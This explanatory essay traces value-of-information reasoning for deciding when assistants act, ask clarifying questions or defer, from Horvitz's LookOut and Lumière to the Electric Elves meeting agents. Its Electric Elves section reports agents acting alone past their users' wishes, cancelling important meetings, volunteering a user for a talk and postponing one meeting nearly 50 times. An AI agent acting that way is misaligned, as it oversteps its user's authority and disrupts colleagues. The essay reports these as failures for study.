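# From mixed-initiative value-of-information reasoning to clarifying questions in AI agents

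## What does it mean to act, ask or defer by expected utility?

In mixed-initiative interaction, either the user or the system may take the next step in a shared task. For example, a calendar assistant that reads an email mentioning lunch on Thursday can add the lunch to the user's calendar, ask whether the user wants it there, or do nothing. Depending on which it chooses, the user may have to delete an unwanted appointment, answer a pointless question, or add the lunch by hand.

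In the 1990s researchers proposed that software should make such choices by calculation, estimating how well each option would turn out on average and taking the best. Mathematical models of robots that help people without fully knowing what those people want used the same comparison in the 2010s. In 2026 agents built on language models also used it to decide whether to ask the user a clarifying question, that is, a question about what a request means or what the user wants. Statisticians and engineers had worked out the underlying theory by the 1960s, mostly for business decisions.

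### Expected utility in the calendar example

The assistant cannot observe the user's goal directly, but it can use evidence such as the wording of an email to estimate the probability p that the user wants a meeting scheduled. It also needs a utility for each outcome, a number for how good that outcome is for the user. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) sets the problem up this way for LookOut, a scheduling assistant for Microsoft Outlook. The user either has the goal or does not, and the system either acts or does not, so there are four outcomes, each with a utility from 0 to 1. The numbers here are for illustration only.

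| | User wants a meeting | User does not want one |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant schedules | 1 | 0 |
| Assistant does nothing | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Doing nothing about a meeting that the user wants still scores 0.2, because the user can enter it by hand.

The expected utility of an option is the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For scheduling, that is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p. For doing nothing, it is 0.2p + 0.8(1 − p) = 0.8 − 0.6p. If p is 0.7, scheduling has an expected utility of 0.7 and doing nothing has 0.38, so the assistant should schedule. If p is 0.3, doing nothing is better, with 0.62 against 0.3 for scheduling. The two options have equal expected utility when p is 0.5, which is called the threshold probability.

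### What an answer is worth

Now suppose the assistant can ask, and the user answers truthfully and does not mind the question. At p = 0.5, the answer is equally likely to be yes or no. The assistant schedules and scores 1 if it is yes, and does nothing and scores 0.8 if it is no, for an average of 0.9. The best available score without the answer was 0.5, so the answer is worth 0.4.

That difference is the value of information: how much better the agent expects its decision to be after an answer than without one, before the cost of asking is subtracted. Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, gave the general definition. They had in mind a manager who can test some parts from a batch before accepting the whole batch, and they used the word "experiment" for anything that yields evidence at a price. A question to a user is an experiment in their sense, with the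 answer as its result. In present-day notation the value of a question q is

VoI(q) = Σ P(y | q) · max EU(a | y) − max EU(a)

where the sum runs over the possible answers y, each maximum runs over the available options a, and EU is expected utility. The left-hand term is the average score of an agent that hears the answer and then chooses. The right-hand term is the score of an agent that chooses now. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use the same formula for language-model agents and credit it to Raiffa and Schlaifer. The two Harvard authors were less sure of their own priority. Of any particular formula in the book they offered "better than even money that it has already appeared somewhere in print".

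The other standard reference is "Information Value Theory", a 1966 article by the Stanford engineer Ronald Howard, which Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. Howard asked how much a company bidding for a contract should pay a clairvoyant to reveal an unknown quantity. The company's own cost could be anywhere between 0 and 1 and the lowest rival bid anywhere between 0 and 2, with all values in each range equally likely. Without the clairvoyant, the best bid is 1.25, which gives an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its own cost would raise the company's expected profit by only 1/96, while learning the lowest rival bid would raise it by 27/96, doubling it.

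The rival bid is only twice as uncertain as the cost, yet it is 27 times as valuable to know. Howard's explanation was that knowing the rival bid lets the company decide whether it wins the contract, whereas knowing its own cost only lets it avoid winning at a loss. Knowing both is worth 29/96, slightly more than the sum of their separate values. The same can happen with questions to a user. The day and the hour of a lunch may each be of little use without the other, so an assistant that weighs its questions one at a time can pass over a pair worth asking.

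The value of the clairvoyant's answer is also an upper limit, because no real source of evidence about a quantity can be worth more than perfect knowledge of it. In the calendar example at p = 0.5, no question about whether the user wants the meeting is worth more than 0.4, however well the assistant words it.

### Why a free answer cannot lower the expected score

In both examples the information had positive value. Free information can never have negative value for a single rational decision-maker, because the agent can always ignore the answer and do what it would have done anyway. It changes course only if the answer makes another option look better.

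The same point can be made geometrically, as Ramsey (1990) did in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, a short note that stayed unpublished for some sixty years. In the calendar example, the score of the best available choice, plotted against p, forms a V that falls from 0.8 when p is 0 to 0.5 at the midpoint, then rises to 1 when p is 1. An answer will move p up or down, but the agent must expect the possible moves to average out to zero, since otherwise it should have changed p already. Its expected score after the answer therefore lies at the current value of p on a straight line between two points of the V. Such a line never dips below the V, so the expected score is never lower than the score without the answer. With a truthful answer, the line runs from 0.8 to 1, and its midpoint of 0.9 is higher than the bottom of the V by the 0.4 calculated above.

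Philosophers usually cite I. J. Good's 1967 proof for this result. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, also credits L. J. Savage (1954). He extends the result to evidence that shifts probabilities without making anything certain, which would cover a user who replies "probably". Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, found another early version of the argument in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

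A free answer can be relevant to what the assistant is unsure about and still have no value, so Ramsey's conclusion that every relevant free fact brings a gain is a little too strong here. Ramsey's agent could adjust its action by small degrees, so the curve in the note bends everywhere. The assistant has only two options, so its curve is made of two straight pieces, and answers have no value if they all leave p on the same piece. Suppose p = 0.9 and a hurried user gives the right answer 80% of the time. A yes raises p to about 0.97 and a no lowers it to about 0.69, which is still well above 0.5, so the assistant schedules either way. The answer reduces the assistant's uncertainty on average, so its expected information gain is positive, but its value of information is zero.

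In 1966, Howard criticized attempts to apply Claude Shannon's theory of communication to decisions. In Shannon's theory, news of losing all one's money on the stock market carries as much information as news of having whale steak for supper if the two are equally probable, but a decision-maker also has to consider their consequences.

The guarantee holds only if the agent revises its probabilities by the standard rule and then takes the best option, and if learning the answer does not itself change what the options are worth. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* (Schwarz, 2021) collects cases where the last condition fails. In the simplest, a reader prefers a crime novel to a biography for the suspense, and can find out for free who the villain is before choosing. The reader is right to refuse, because knowing would spoil the suspense. In another case, someone has filled two boxes with money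 based on a prediction of whether the chooser will look for evidence first, so that looking goes with a smaller prize. Questions to users can create the first kind of problem. For example, asking people whether they would like a surprise party spoils the surprise. For an assistant, it is probably simplest to subtract the lost surprise from the value of asking.

The guarantee also concerns averages. An honest but mistaken answer can still lead the assistant to do the wrong thing on a particular Thursday.

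### What the question costs

If questions placed no burden on the user, an assistant could never expect to lose by asking one more, so it would ask about everything that might matter. But each question takes the user's time and effort and interrupts them. Raiffa and Schlaifer subtract this loss, measured in the same units as utility, from the value of the information to get the net gain. The assistant should ask the question with the highest net gain if that gain is above zero, and otherwise take the best option now.

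With a truthful user, the value of information in the calendar example is 0.8 times the smaller of p and 1 − p. If asking a question lowers utility by 0.1, the assistant should ask when p is between 0.125 and 0.875. It should do nothing when p is below that range and schedule without asking when p is above it. If asking lowers utility by 0.3, the range shrinks to between 0.375 and 0.625. If asking lowers utility by more than 0.4, the assistant should never ask, even when it has no idea what the user wants.

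Higher stakes have the opposite effect, widening the range of p over which asking is worthwhile. If we multiply every number in the table by ten, as if the meeting were a job interview, but leave the cost of asking at 0.1, asking is worthwhile at any p between 0.0125 and 0.9875. A fixed rule such as "ask when less than 90% sure" would apply the same threshold to the lunch and the interview.

All this requires somebody to put annoyance and missed meetings on one scale. For an act that brings "a serious administrative annoyance" with no obvious price, Raiffa and Schlaifer advise asking how many dollars the decision-maker would pay to avoid the annoyance and subtracting that sum. Instead of dollars, a clinic director considering a new drug might use patients cured as the unit for both the final choice and the loss from further trials. For a calendar assistant, the natural unit may be the user's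 time, with a few seconds to answer a question weighed against a few minutes to repair a wrong entry. The burden of a question can also vary, since the same question is partly a service if the user wants the meeting and only an interruption if they don't. The theory needs little change to allow for this.

### Two meanings of "defer"

An assistant that neither acts nor asks at once is sometimes said to defer, and the word covers two quite different things.

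Deferring can mean waiting for a better moment to act or ask. Horvitz uses the word for putting off an action until it will distract the user less. Suppose the user is absorbed in other work, so that asking a question now would lower utility by 0.45, while asking in ten minutes would lower it by only 0.1, plus 0.05 for the wait. At p = 0.5, asking now has an expected utility of 0.9 − 0.45 = 0.45, which is worse than acting on a guess. Waiting and then asking has an expected utility of 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.75, the best of the three.

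Deferring can also mean handing the decision to the user. For example, the assistant might draft an appointment and let the user save or discard it. If users know what they want and choosing takes no time or effort, handing over at p = 0.5 is worth 0.9, the same as getting a truthful answer to a question, since the right thing happens in either case. The two options differ when users make mistakes, because only an assistant that asked still makes the decision and can weigh an odd answer against everything else in the email.

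### What the calculation requires

Raiffa and Schlaifer expected the decision-maker to list the possible acts, the possible states of the world, and the available experiments with their possible results, and then to assign utilities and probabilities to them. They thought the list of acts worth considering had to come from intuition, because no formal method would produce it. To use this approach, an assistant needs beliefs about the user's goals, utilities for the outcomes, a model of how people answer questions, and an estimate of the disutility of asking.

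Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, build their language-model assistant from the same parts, with separate terms for the effort of reading a question and the effort of answering it. They use "value of information" differently, for the whole expected score after an answer, without subtracting the score of acting now. This makes no difference to the decision when the assistant's action ends the exchange, because they then compare that score, minus the two effort terms, with the score of acting now.

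The model of how people answer is easy to overlook, and an error in it can break the guarantee about free information. Suppose p is again 0.9 and the hurried user is right 80% of the time, but the assistant treats every answer as certain. It calculates that a free question is worth 0.08, so it asks, and it does nothing whenever the user says no. Its true average score is 0.82, compared with 0.9 if it had scheduled the meeting without asking.

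In Raiffa and Schlaifer's 1961 theory, the manager who makes the decision also pays for the evidence and bears the consequences, so the utilities in the calculation are the manager's own. An assistant takes up the user's attention and works toward the user's goals, so the calculation should use the user's utilities. The assistant's designers must guess how much the user values each outcome, ask the user, or have the program infer it from the user's behavior.

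## How did assistants of the 1990s decide when to ask?

In 1997 designers were still arguing about whether software should take the initiative at all. Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory debated the question at two conferences that year, and *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research opened his 1999 paper on LookOut with the same dispute and proposed a way to combine direct manipulation with interface agents.

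### Agents and direct manipulation

Shneiderman had coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 for interfaces in which users point at visible objects, see the result within about a tenth of a second, and can reverse it. One of his examples plotted the records of 4,700 young offenders as dots on a screen. An odd line of dots came from a set of drug arrests in one county on one day. He doubted anyone could have programmed an agent to look for that pattern. He also held that people who see the options and make the choices themselves will take responsibility for the results, which he called the central issue of the debate.

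Maes wanted programs that learn a person's habits and interests and act on them unprompted. She argued that the web was too large and changeable to lay out on a screen, that most new users had no training, and that overloaded people have to delegate. She said she would want someone else to repair her car even if she had a perfect interface for doing it herself. Her laboratory's Kasbah agents bought and sold second-hand goods for their owners. A student could tell one to sell a CD within two months, starting at $12 and going no lower than $9.

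Maes and Shneiderman ended up fairly close. Maes called agents a complement to good interfaces and said that users must be able to bypass them. Shneiderman accepted adaptive programs as long as the part that users see stays predictable. But neither offered a way to decide whether a program should act on a particular guess at a particular moment. Maes came nearest when an audience member asked about cockpits and medical systems. She replied that she worked on problems where errors did little harm, such as suggesting a dull web page. That answer separates suitable tasks from unsuitable ones, whereas an expected-utility calculation also accounts for how likely an error is, so it can distinguish between occasions within a task.

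### Lumière offered help but did not ask

By the time of the debate, Horvitz and others at Microsoft had spent several years on an assistant for the Excel spreadsheet. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes how they began by having people play the assistant. Experts in another room watched a copy of the screen and typed advice to subjects of varying skill, who were working on spreadsheet tasks and believed that an experimental help system was following them. The experts did not know what the tasks were. They could work out what a subject was trying to do, but they found it hard and were usually unsure.

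Poor advice could mislead subjects, who took it seriously and started trying out the features it described. The experts saw this as a sign that they had guessed correctly and sent more advice of the same kind. With practice, the experts grew more cautious and began to write conditional advice, such as "if you are trying to do x, then...". A hint like that partly serves as a question, since users can ignore it if the condition is false, though they still have to read it.

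The prototype that followed used a Bayesian network, a set of variables linked by conditional probabilities, to reason about roughly 40 problems that Excel users run into. Its evidence included long searches through menus, sudden pauses and undone commands, with older actions counting for less. If the user typed a query, the program also searched it for about 600 terms. It then estimated how likely each problem was and, separately, how likely the user was to want help at that moment. When the probability of wanting help passed a threshold, the program opened a small window of suggestions. Users could adjust the threshold with a "volume control". If they ignored the window, it closed with a brief apology, and the program did not offer help again until the most likely topics changed.

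Lumière used a single threshold to choose between offering help and staying quiet. Horvitz and colleagues had experimented early on with approximations to the value of information, and they noted that a program could ask people about their goals. But their Excel prototype only monitored users and waited for queries, as did the simpler Office Assistant that Microsoft derived from it.

### Twelve principles

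LookOut added the option of asking the user. Horvitz presents it as a test case for twelve design principles, four of which address when to act or ask. The system should allow for uncertainty about the user's goals, consider the user's attention when timing its services, weigh the expected costs and benefits of acting, and use dialogue to resolve important uncertainties without bothering the user needlessly.

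Several of Horvitz's other principles limit the damage from a wrong decision. Users should be able to easily start or dismiss the service and correct its results, and the system should attempt less when it is less sure. Horvitz also says the system should provide automation worth having, behave politely, remember recent exchanges, and keep learning.

The damage-limiting principles also change the utilities in the calculation. An unwanted appointment scores more than the 0 it had in the calendar example if users can delete it with one click, and an overlooked meeting scores more than 0.2 if they can call up the assistant with one click. Either change reduces what the assistant can gain by asking.

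### LookOut, step by step

When a user opens an email, LookOut estimates the probability that the user will want to look at the calendar or schedule something. It uses a support vector machine, a statistical method that learns from examples to tell two kinds of text apart. Horvitz trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of which were relevant to the calendar.

That even split could be a problem, because probably far fewer than half the messages in most inboxes are about meetings. If the true share were one in ten, a message that the classifier rated at 0.5 would have about a 0.1 probability of being about a meeting. Horvitz does not mention a correction for this. LookOut can retrain on the user's mail, counting a message as relevant if the user opens the calendar soon after reading it. This should reduce the error over time.

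LookOut then does nothing, asks or acts, depending on the probability that the user wants the service. In its most elaborate mode, an animated character asks the question aloud, and the user can reply "sure" or "go away". How long the character waits also depends on that probability, and it waits longer if the user says "hmmm". If the user doesn't answer, the character makes an apologetic gesture and disappears.

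If LookOut decides to act, or the user says yes, it searches the message for a date and time. It interprets "tomorrow" relative to the day the sender wrote the message. It then fills in an appointment and shows it to the user, who can edit and save it. If it cannot find a specific time, it opens the calendar at the most relevant day, week or month. So even when LookOut acts without asking, it leaves the last step to the user, who can usually dismiss a wrong guess by closing a window.

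A separate model sets how long LookOut waits before making the offer. Horvitz built it by recording how long several users spent on a message before they opened the scheduling service manually. This delay grew with the length of the message along an S-shaped curve, and in the example Horvitz plots, it lasts only seconds. LookOut uses a default curve based on such data, but it can also fit a curve to an individual user or wait for a fixed time that the user chooses.

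### Where the thresholds come from

Horvitz starts with an assistant that can only act or do nothing. Plotted against p, the expected utilities of the two options are straight lines, which cross at the threshold probability

p* = U / (U + M)

where U is the utility lost by acting when the user does not have the goal, and M is the utility lost by doing nothing when the user does. In the calendar example, U is 0.8 − 0 and M is 1 − 0.2, so both are 0.8 and the threshold is 0.5.

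The threshold depends on the situation. On a large screen, an unwanted appointment may not cover anything the user is looking at. If this raises its score from 0 to 0.4, the threshold falls to about 0.33. For a user in a hurry, a meeting the assistant overlooks may score 0 instead of 0.2, which lowers the threshold to about 0.44. When the user is deep in other work, an unwanted appointment does more harm, so the threshold rises.

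Next Horvitz adds asking as another option, with one utility for asking a user who has the goal and another for asking a user who does not. Someone has to supply both numbers. If the user answers truthfully and the assistant does as the answer indicates, they follow from the rest of the table. The result is what the best action would have scored, minus the cost of asking. With a cost of 0.2, the calendar table becomes:

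| | User wants a meeting | User does not want one |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant schedules | 1 | 0 |
| Assistant does nothing | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Assistant asks first | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The expected utility of asking is 0.8p + 0.6(1 − p) = 0.6 + 0.2p. It equals the expected utility of doing nothing, 0.8 − 0.6p, when p is 0.25, and the expected utility of scheduling, p, when p is 0.75. The assistant should therefore do nothing when p is below 0.25, ask when p is between 0.25 and 0.75, and schedule when p is above 0.75.

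Asking incurs a loss of c. Compared with doing nothing, it has a probability p of preventing a missed meeting, which would incur a loss of M, so asking is better when p × M is greater than c. Compared with scheduling, it has a probability 1 − p of preventing an unwanted appointment, which would incur a loss of U, so asking is better when (1 − p) × U is greater than c. Asking is therefore the best choice when p is between c/M and 1 − c/U. If M and U are both 0.8, this range vanishes when c reaches 0.4, because both thresholds are then 0.5. It would also vanish with c at 0.2 if better design halved both losses to 0.4, so an assistant whose mistakes are easy to repair may have little reason to ask.

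Horvitz derives the two thresholds without mentioning the value of information, but the calculation is the same. In his graph, the expected utility of asking is another straight line. If the user answers truthfully, this line is the expected score after an answer minus the penalty for asking. Its height above the better of the other two lines is the value of information minus that penalty. At p = 0.5, asking scores 0.7 and the other options score 0.5. The gain of 0.2 is the 0.4 value of a truthful answer minus the 0.2 penalty for asking.

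Separate utilities for the two kinds of user also let the penalty for asking depend on whether the user wants the meeting. Suppose a question lowers utility by 0.1 if the user wants the meeting and by 0.3 if not. The assistant should then ask when the probability that the user wants the meeting is between 0.3 and about 0.83, so it does nothing in more of the unlikely cases and asks in more of the likely ones.

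The same two numbers can account for mistaken answers if whoever supplies them knows roughly how common mistakes are. If the hurried user answers correctly 80% of the time, the line for asking a free question runs from 0.64 to 0.84, and at p = 0.9 it is below the line for scheduling.

Users can replace LookOut's default utilities with their own or set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz points out that thresholds set this way still imply utilities. For example, a user who sets them at 0.1 and 0.6 is treating a missed meeting as ten times as bad as a question, and an unwanted appointment as two and a half times as bad as a question. Few users would probably recognize this as their opinion, but they could still adjust the thresholds until they were happy with the assistant's behavior.

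Shneiderman had ended the 1997 debate by calling for studies of real users doing real tasks. The only user study of LookOut in Horvitz's paper is the timing data from several users. The paper reports no controlled test of the decision rule against a fixed rule or against Outlook without an assistant. The mathematics shows which option is best if the probabilities and utilities are right, but it remained open whether LookOut's were right and whether its users were better off.

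### When the answer is hard to hear

Asking a question aloud adds a new uncertainty, because the speech recognizer may mishear the reply. *Harnessing Models of Users' Goals to Mediate Clarification Dialog* (Horvitz and Paek, 2001) describes DeepListener, a module built to handle this uncertainty and first tried with LookOut. After each reply, DeepListener chooses among five actions, including carrying out the service, asking the user to repeat the answer, and asking about a noise. Horvitz and Paek assigned a utility to each action in each of five situations, for a total of 25 utilities, compared with six in LookOut.

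DeepListener combines evidence from successive replies. In one session, the user sat about four feet from a laptop's microphone in a noisy room and said "ummm... okay". The system heard this with low confidence and asked the user to repeat it. The user said "yes", which the system also heard with low confidence, but this time it went ahead. Suppose that p starts at 0.5, that the system acts above 0.75, and that it is twice as likely to hear a low-confidence yes when the user means yes as when the user doesn't. The first low-confidence yes raises p to 0.67, which is below the threshold, and the second raises it to 0.8. A system that treated each reply separately would have reached only 0.67 both times.

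Horvitz and Paek's DeepListener also models users' frustration as growing with each explicit turn. At some point the best action is to stop repeating the question and discuss what is going wrong, for example by suggesting that the user move the microphone. The calendar calculation could include the same effect. If the penalty for asking rose from 0.2 for the first question to 0.3 for the second and 0.4 for the third, the range in which asking is worthwhile would shrink and then disappear.

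Paek and Horvitz (2000) applied the approach to whole conversations in *Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty*. Their system, Quartet, keeps track of whether the user is paying attention, whether the words came through, whether their meaning is clear, and whether the user is taking part in the exchange. It first uses expected utility to choose a type of response, such as providing the service, checking its understanding or asking for a repeat. Then it uses the value of information to choose what to ask about. If the trouble is with the sound, for instance, it may ask whether other people have just come into the area.

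An exact calculation would have to consider every possible sequence of questions, so Quartet looks only for the best next question. Paek and Horvitz cite earlier research that found this approximation works reasonably well, although it can miss pairs of questions that are useful only together. They also list an approximation that takes less computation. It chooses questions by expected information gain, so it may pick ones whose answers would not change what the system does.

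In one example, the calculation ruled out asking a question. A visitor to the Bayesian Receptionist, a prototype for Microsoft's front desks, said "Hi, I'm here to visit Fred Smith. Can you contact him?" The speech recognizer garbled the second sentence into "way you contact in", but the system still gave a high probability to the goal of visiting someone. Correcting the error would not have changed what the system did next, so it offered to call Fred Smith without asking the visitor to repeat anything.

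The main evidence for both systems is sample conversations like these. In 2001 Horvitz and Paek were still testing DeepListener against a simpler speech system.

### Learning what an interruption costs

In LookOut and DeepListener, the cost of asking was a number that a designer or user had supplied. It obviously varies with what the user is doing, so Microsoft researchers next tried to estimate it from data. Horvitz and Apacible (2003), in *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption*, define the expected cost of an interruption D as

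ECI(D) = Σ P(s | E) · C(D, s)

where the sum runs over the states s that the user might be in, E is the evidence from the computer and its surroundings, and C is what the user would pay to avoid the interruption in that state. Suppose a user would pay $3 to avoid a phone call while concentrating and $0.50 while browsing. If the user has a 60% chance of being in the middle of something that needs concentration, the expected cost of a call is $2. Horvitz and Apacible found that people were comfortable naming such prices. An assistant could use the result as its cost of asking, provided that its other utilities were also in dollars.

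To estimate the probabilities, Horvitz and Apacible filmed people over the shoulder as they worked and recorded their computer activity, calendar entries, nearby conversation and whether they were facing the screen. The subjects later watched the video and marked when an interruption would have had a low, medium or high cost, and a program learned a Bayesian network from the labels. For one network, the researchers divided five hours of a single subject's work into 9,384 two-second cases, built the network from a random 85% and tested it on the rest.

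That test is easier than it looks because the subject's state changed only 202 times in the five hours, so most test cases fell within seconds of a nearly identical training case. Predicting the same person's state on another day would be harder. The network also forecast the time until the user reached a low-cost period lasting at least five minutes, which an assistant needs to know to decide whether to postpone a question.

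*BusyBody* (Horvitz, Koch and Apacible, 2004) replaced video labeling, which takes a lot of effort, with a pop-up window that occasionally asked users whether they were busy. In an earlier version, people rated how disruptive an interruption would be as low, medium or high, but participants found it easier to choose between "Busy" and "Not Busy". If someone was using the computer or talking and ignored the window for 60 seconds, the system recorded them as busy.

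Four Microsoft employees ran BusyBody for several weeks and produced between 470 and 2,365 training cases each. On cases set aside for testing, the models for the two participants with the most cases were right 85% and 87% of the time, while the other two were right 70% and 71% of the time. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often each person was busy, because always guessing "busy" would be right 80% of the time for someone who was busy 80% of the time.

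BusyBody had to interrupt participants to learn how disruptive interruptions were to them. Its pop-ups appeared at random times, within an hourly limit that the participants had chosen, and it did not calculate whether each one was worth the disruption. The participants found the pop-ups somewhat annoying but stayed good-humored about them.

*Bayesphone* (Horvitz et al., 2005) describes a prototype that decides whether a call should interrupt the phone's owner. Horvitz and colleagues calculated the value of asking the owner in real time. They computed the policies in advance and stored them on the phone. Asking is itself an interruption, so by the threshold rule it can be worthwhile only if the question disturbs the owner less than an unwanted call would.

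## Why did few assistants use the explicit calculation?

Microsoft's researchers had prototypes that compared acting, asking and doing nothing by expected utility, but the method mostly stayed in the laboratory. Several things could explain this. People find it hard to state their utilities, and experts had to build models of users' goals by hand for each program. Planning several questions ahead takes a lot of computation. Users also resent bad interruptions, which may have put companies off assistants that interrupt at all. The decision rule itself could also be at fault.

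### What the Office Assistant left out

The Office Assistant, which Microsoft shipped in January 1997, was an animated character, most famously a paper clip, that answered questions about Office programs and offered tips. It grew out of the Lumière prototype for Excel. A year later, Horvitz and colleagues reported that the Assistant covered far more goals than Lumière, up to thousands in each program, but used shallower models. It kept no record of the user's skills and considered only a few recent actions. If the user typed a question, it ignored what the user had just been doing. It also dropped Lumière's method of deciding when to interrupt, so users saw the results of the Bayesian model only if they asked for help.

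Microsoft's *More about learning from the past*, an account from the Office side, fits this description. The designers wanted people to be able to click on the character at any time and get help with their latest task. If someone clicked Print, then Cancel, then Print again, the character was meant to suggest help with printing.

For unprompted tips, the Office team instead used fairly simple rules to bring up the character, Horvitz explains in *Lumiere Project*. His group had worried that this would distract people, and hoped that later versions would use Lumière's probabilities, along with windows that users did not have to close. Salon's *Tough Room for the 'Toons* (1997), which draws on an interview with Horvitz, describes the periodic tips as essentially random. On either account, the program did not weigh the likely benefit of a tip against the disruption.

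Few random tips would be worth showing under the threshold rule. If a user has one of 40 problems and a tip is equally likely to address any of them, the tip has a 1 in 40 chance of being relevant. Showing it is then worthwhile only if the benefit of a relevant tip is more than 39 times the harm of an irrelevant one.

Salon quoted users who called the Assistant "pesky", "annoying" and "rude". Steven Sinofsky, who led the Office 97 design team, replied that feedback had been overwhelmingly positive and that newsgroup posts were a poor sample of users. Neither the posts nor Sinofsky's conversations with corporate customers measure how much the tips helped or disturbed people. If people disliked the interruptions, that counts against the design Microsoft shipped, which did not use expected utility to choose when to interrupt.

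The Lumière paper reports no trial of the system's unprompted help in everyday work, so it doesn't show that users would have liked the interruptions. Hui and Boutilier (2006) later tested another decision-theoretic help system in a preliminary user study, which revealed problems with the prototype but gave encouraging results overall.

The calculation is supposed to include users' dislike of bad interruptions, but it can underestimate the harm if it considers one tip at a time. Sinofsky told Salon that Microsoft had learned from an earlier product to let users switch such characters off. Suppose a bad tip carries a 2% chance that the user will switch off an assistant that would otherwise have saved them ten hours in total. The expected loss from that tip is 12 minutes, on top of the distraction.

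### The work behind each model

Lumière needed a lot of preparation to work with a single program. Ordinary Excel did not report what its users were doing, so Horvitz and colleagues worked with Excel's developers on a special version, and even that reported only some mouse and keyboard actions. They then wrote a small programming language to turn raw events into more meaningful ones, such as "menu surfing" and "mouse meandering". For some kinds of evidence, experts also had to estimate how long an action stayed relevant and how quickly its relevance then faded, sometimes expressing this as a half-life counted in further user actions.

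A word processor would have required redoing much of this work. Horvitz and colleagues do not say why the Office team simplified the models, but covering thousands of goals at Lumière's level of detail would have been an enormous job.

This doesn't fully explain why the Assistant also lacked Lumière's threshold for offering help. Users set that threshold themselves, so nobody had to work out their utilities. The program did have to estimate whether the user wanted help, and with shallow models that estimate might have been poor. But even a rough estimate would probably have been better than a random tip.

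### Electric Elves

In 2000 a research group at the University of Southern California let software agents manage its meetings. Each of about ten users had an agent called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, volunteer its user to give a talk and order lunch. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes how the agents chose when to hand a decision to the user.

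At first the agents learned rules from examples. When a decision came up, Friday recorded about a dozen facts about the situation and asked the user what to do and whether it should make such decisions alone in future. From the answers it learned two decision trees (branching sets of if-then rules), one to choose the action and one to choose whether to hand the decision to the user. After handing over a decision, an agent waited indefinitely for a reply, sometimes while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers therefore had the agents act alone if no reply came within five minutes.

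This version made serious mistakes. Tambe's agent cancelled a meeting with the division director and volunteered Tambe for a presentation that he did not want to give. Pynadath's agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out. Another agent postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. The rules imitated users' past choices without any estimate of how much harm a mistake would do.

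Scerri and colleagues cite Horvitz's work as an example of handing over when that has a higher expected utility than acting. They object to making this choice only once, because the user may not reply. Their second version planned a sequence of steps in advance. For example, an agent could ask the user, wait until time T, and then take the decision back. If the quality of each party's decision stays constant over time, the expected utility of this plan is

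EU = ∫₀ᵀ f(t) · [Q_user − W(t)] dt + P(no reply by T) · [Q_agent − W(T)]

where f(t) is the probability density of a reply at time t, Q is the expected quality of a decision by the user or the agent, and W(t) is the cost to the whole group of waiting until t. The agent could also delay the meeting, which had an immediate cost but gave the user more time.

Scerri and colleagues calculated the expected utility of several plans, assuming that the cost of waiting grows exponentially:

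| | Small meeting, user in the office | Large meeting, user away from the department |
|---|---|---|
| Agent decides at once | 14.8 | 14.6 |
| Agent asks and keeps waiting | −277 | −2 × 10¹⁷ |
| Agent asks, then decides if there is no reply | 41.9 | 14.6 |
| Agent asks, delays the meeting, then decides | 42.05 | 7.7 |

Asking is valuable when the user is likely to reply soon, but only if the agent can take the decision back. Delaying the meeting helps very slightly when the meeting is small and does harm when it is large, because the delay inconveniences more people.

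The agents planned by solving a Markov decision process, a model for choosing a series of actions whose results are uncertain. Over seven months, they monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half the meetings were delayed or cancelled, and the agents usually made at least half of those changes without asking. The second version never repeated the first version's serious mistakes, and its errors were mostly minor, such as asking a few minutes too early.

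This is good evidence that such a system could work in a real office, but weaker evidence about why it worked. The researchers were among the users, had no comparison group, and gave the agents an infinite penalty for rescheduling a meeting four or more times, which alone would have prevented the 50 postponements. People also adapted to the agents, some by coming to meetings a minute or two early in case their agent decided they were late and delayed the meeting.

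The inputs were still hard to get. Scerri and colleagues thought users probably couldn't express what they knew as rewards and probabilities, so they let users set firm limits instead. Some users forbade their agents to move meetings to lunchtime, and a user could require an agent to ask before acting. The agents used people's locations to help estimate whether they would be on time, and some users felt that this invaded their privacy. *Electric Elves* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008) lists privacy among the project's main lessons.

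### Asking people for their utilities

If designers cannot guess a person's utilities, a program can ask for them, but reliable answers are hard to get. In a standard method, an interviewer describes a health condition and a pill that will either cure it or cause a painless death. The interviewer varies the chance of a cure until the person is indifferent between taking the pill and living with the condition. If the person is indifferent at a 90% chance of a cure, the condition has a utility of 0.9, on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1. People need training to answer such questions, many still give inconsistent answers, and different methods produce different utilities for the same person.

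*Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) proposed asking only about utilities that could affect the decision. In its example of prenatal testing, a woman can choose one of two tests, each with some risk of miscarriage, or no test, and she may later have to decide whether to end the pregnancy. The model has 108 possible outcomes, too many to ask about one by one. Doctors had often avoided the problem by using a single set of utilities for everyone, which led them to recommend testing to all women over 35.

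The program starts with a probability distribution over utilities, based on earlier interviews with other women. It finds the best strategy given that distribution, then calculates the value of information for each possible question (Howard, 1966). It asks the most valuable question, updates the distribution and repeats. It stops when the expected loss from acting on the current distribution falls below a chosen threshold.

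Chajewska and colleagues tested this on the recorded utilities of 51 women, using some of the records to build the starting distribution and the rest to simulate new patients. With the looser of two thresholds, the program needed an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the woman's age. On a scale from 0 to 1, its recommendations were on average 0.01 to 0.04 worse than the best strategy for each woman. With the stricter threshold, it needed an average of 5.9 to 9.0 questions, and its recommendations were on average 0.001 to 0.015 worse than the best strategy.

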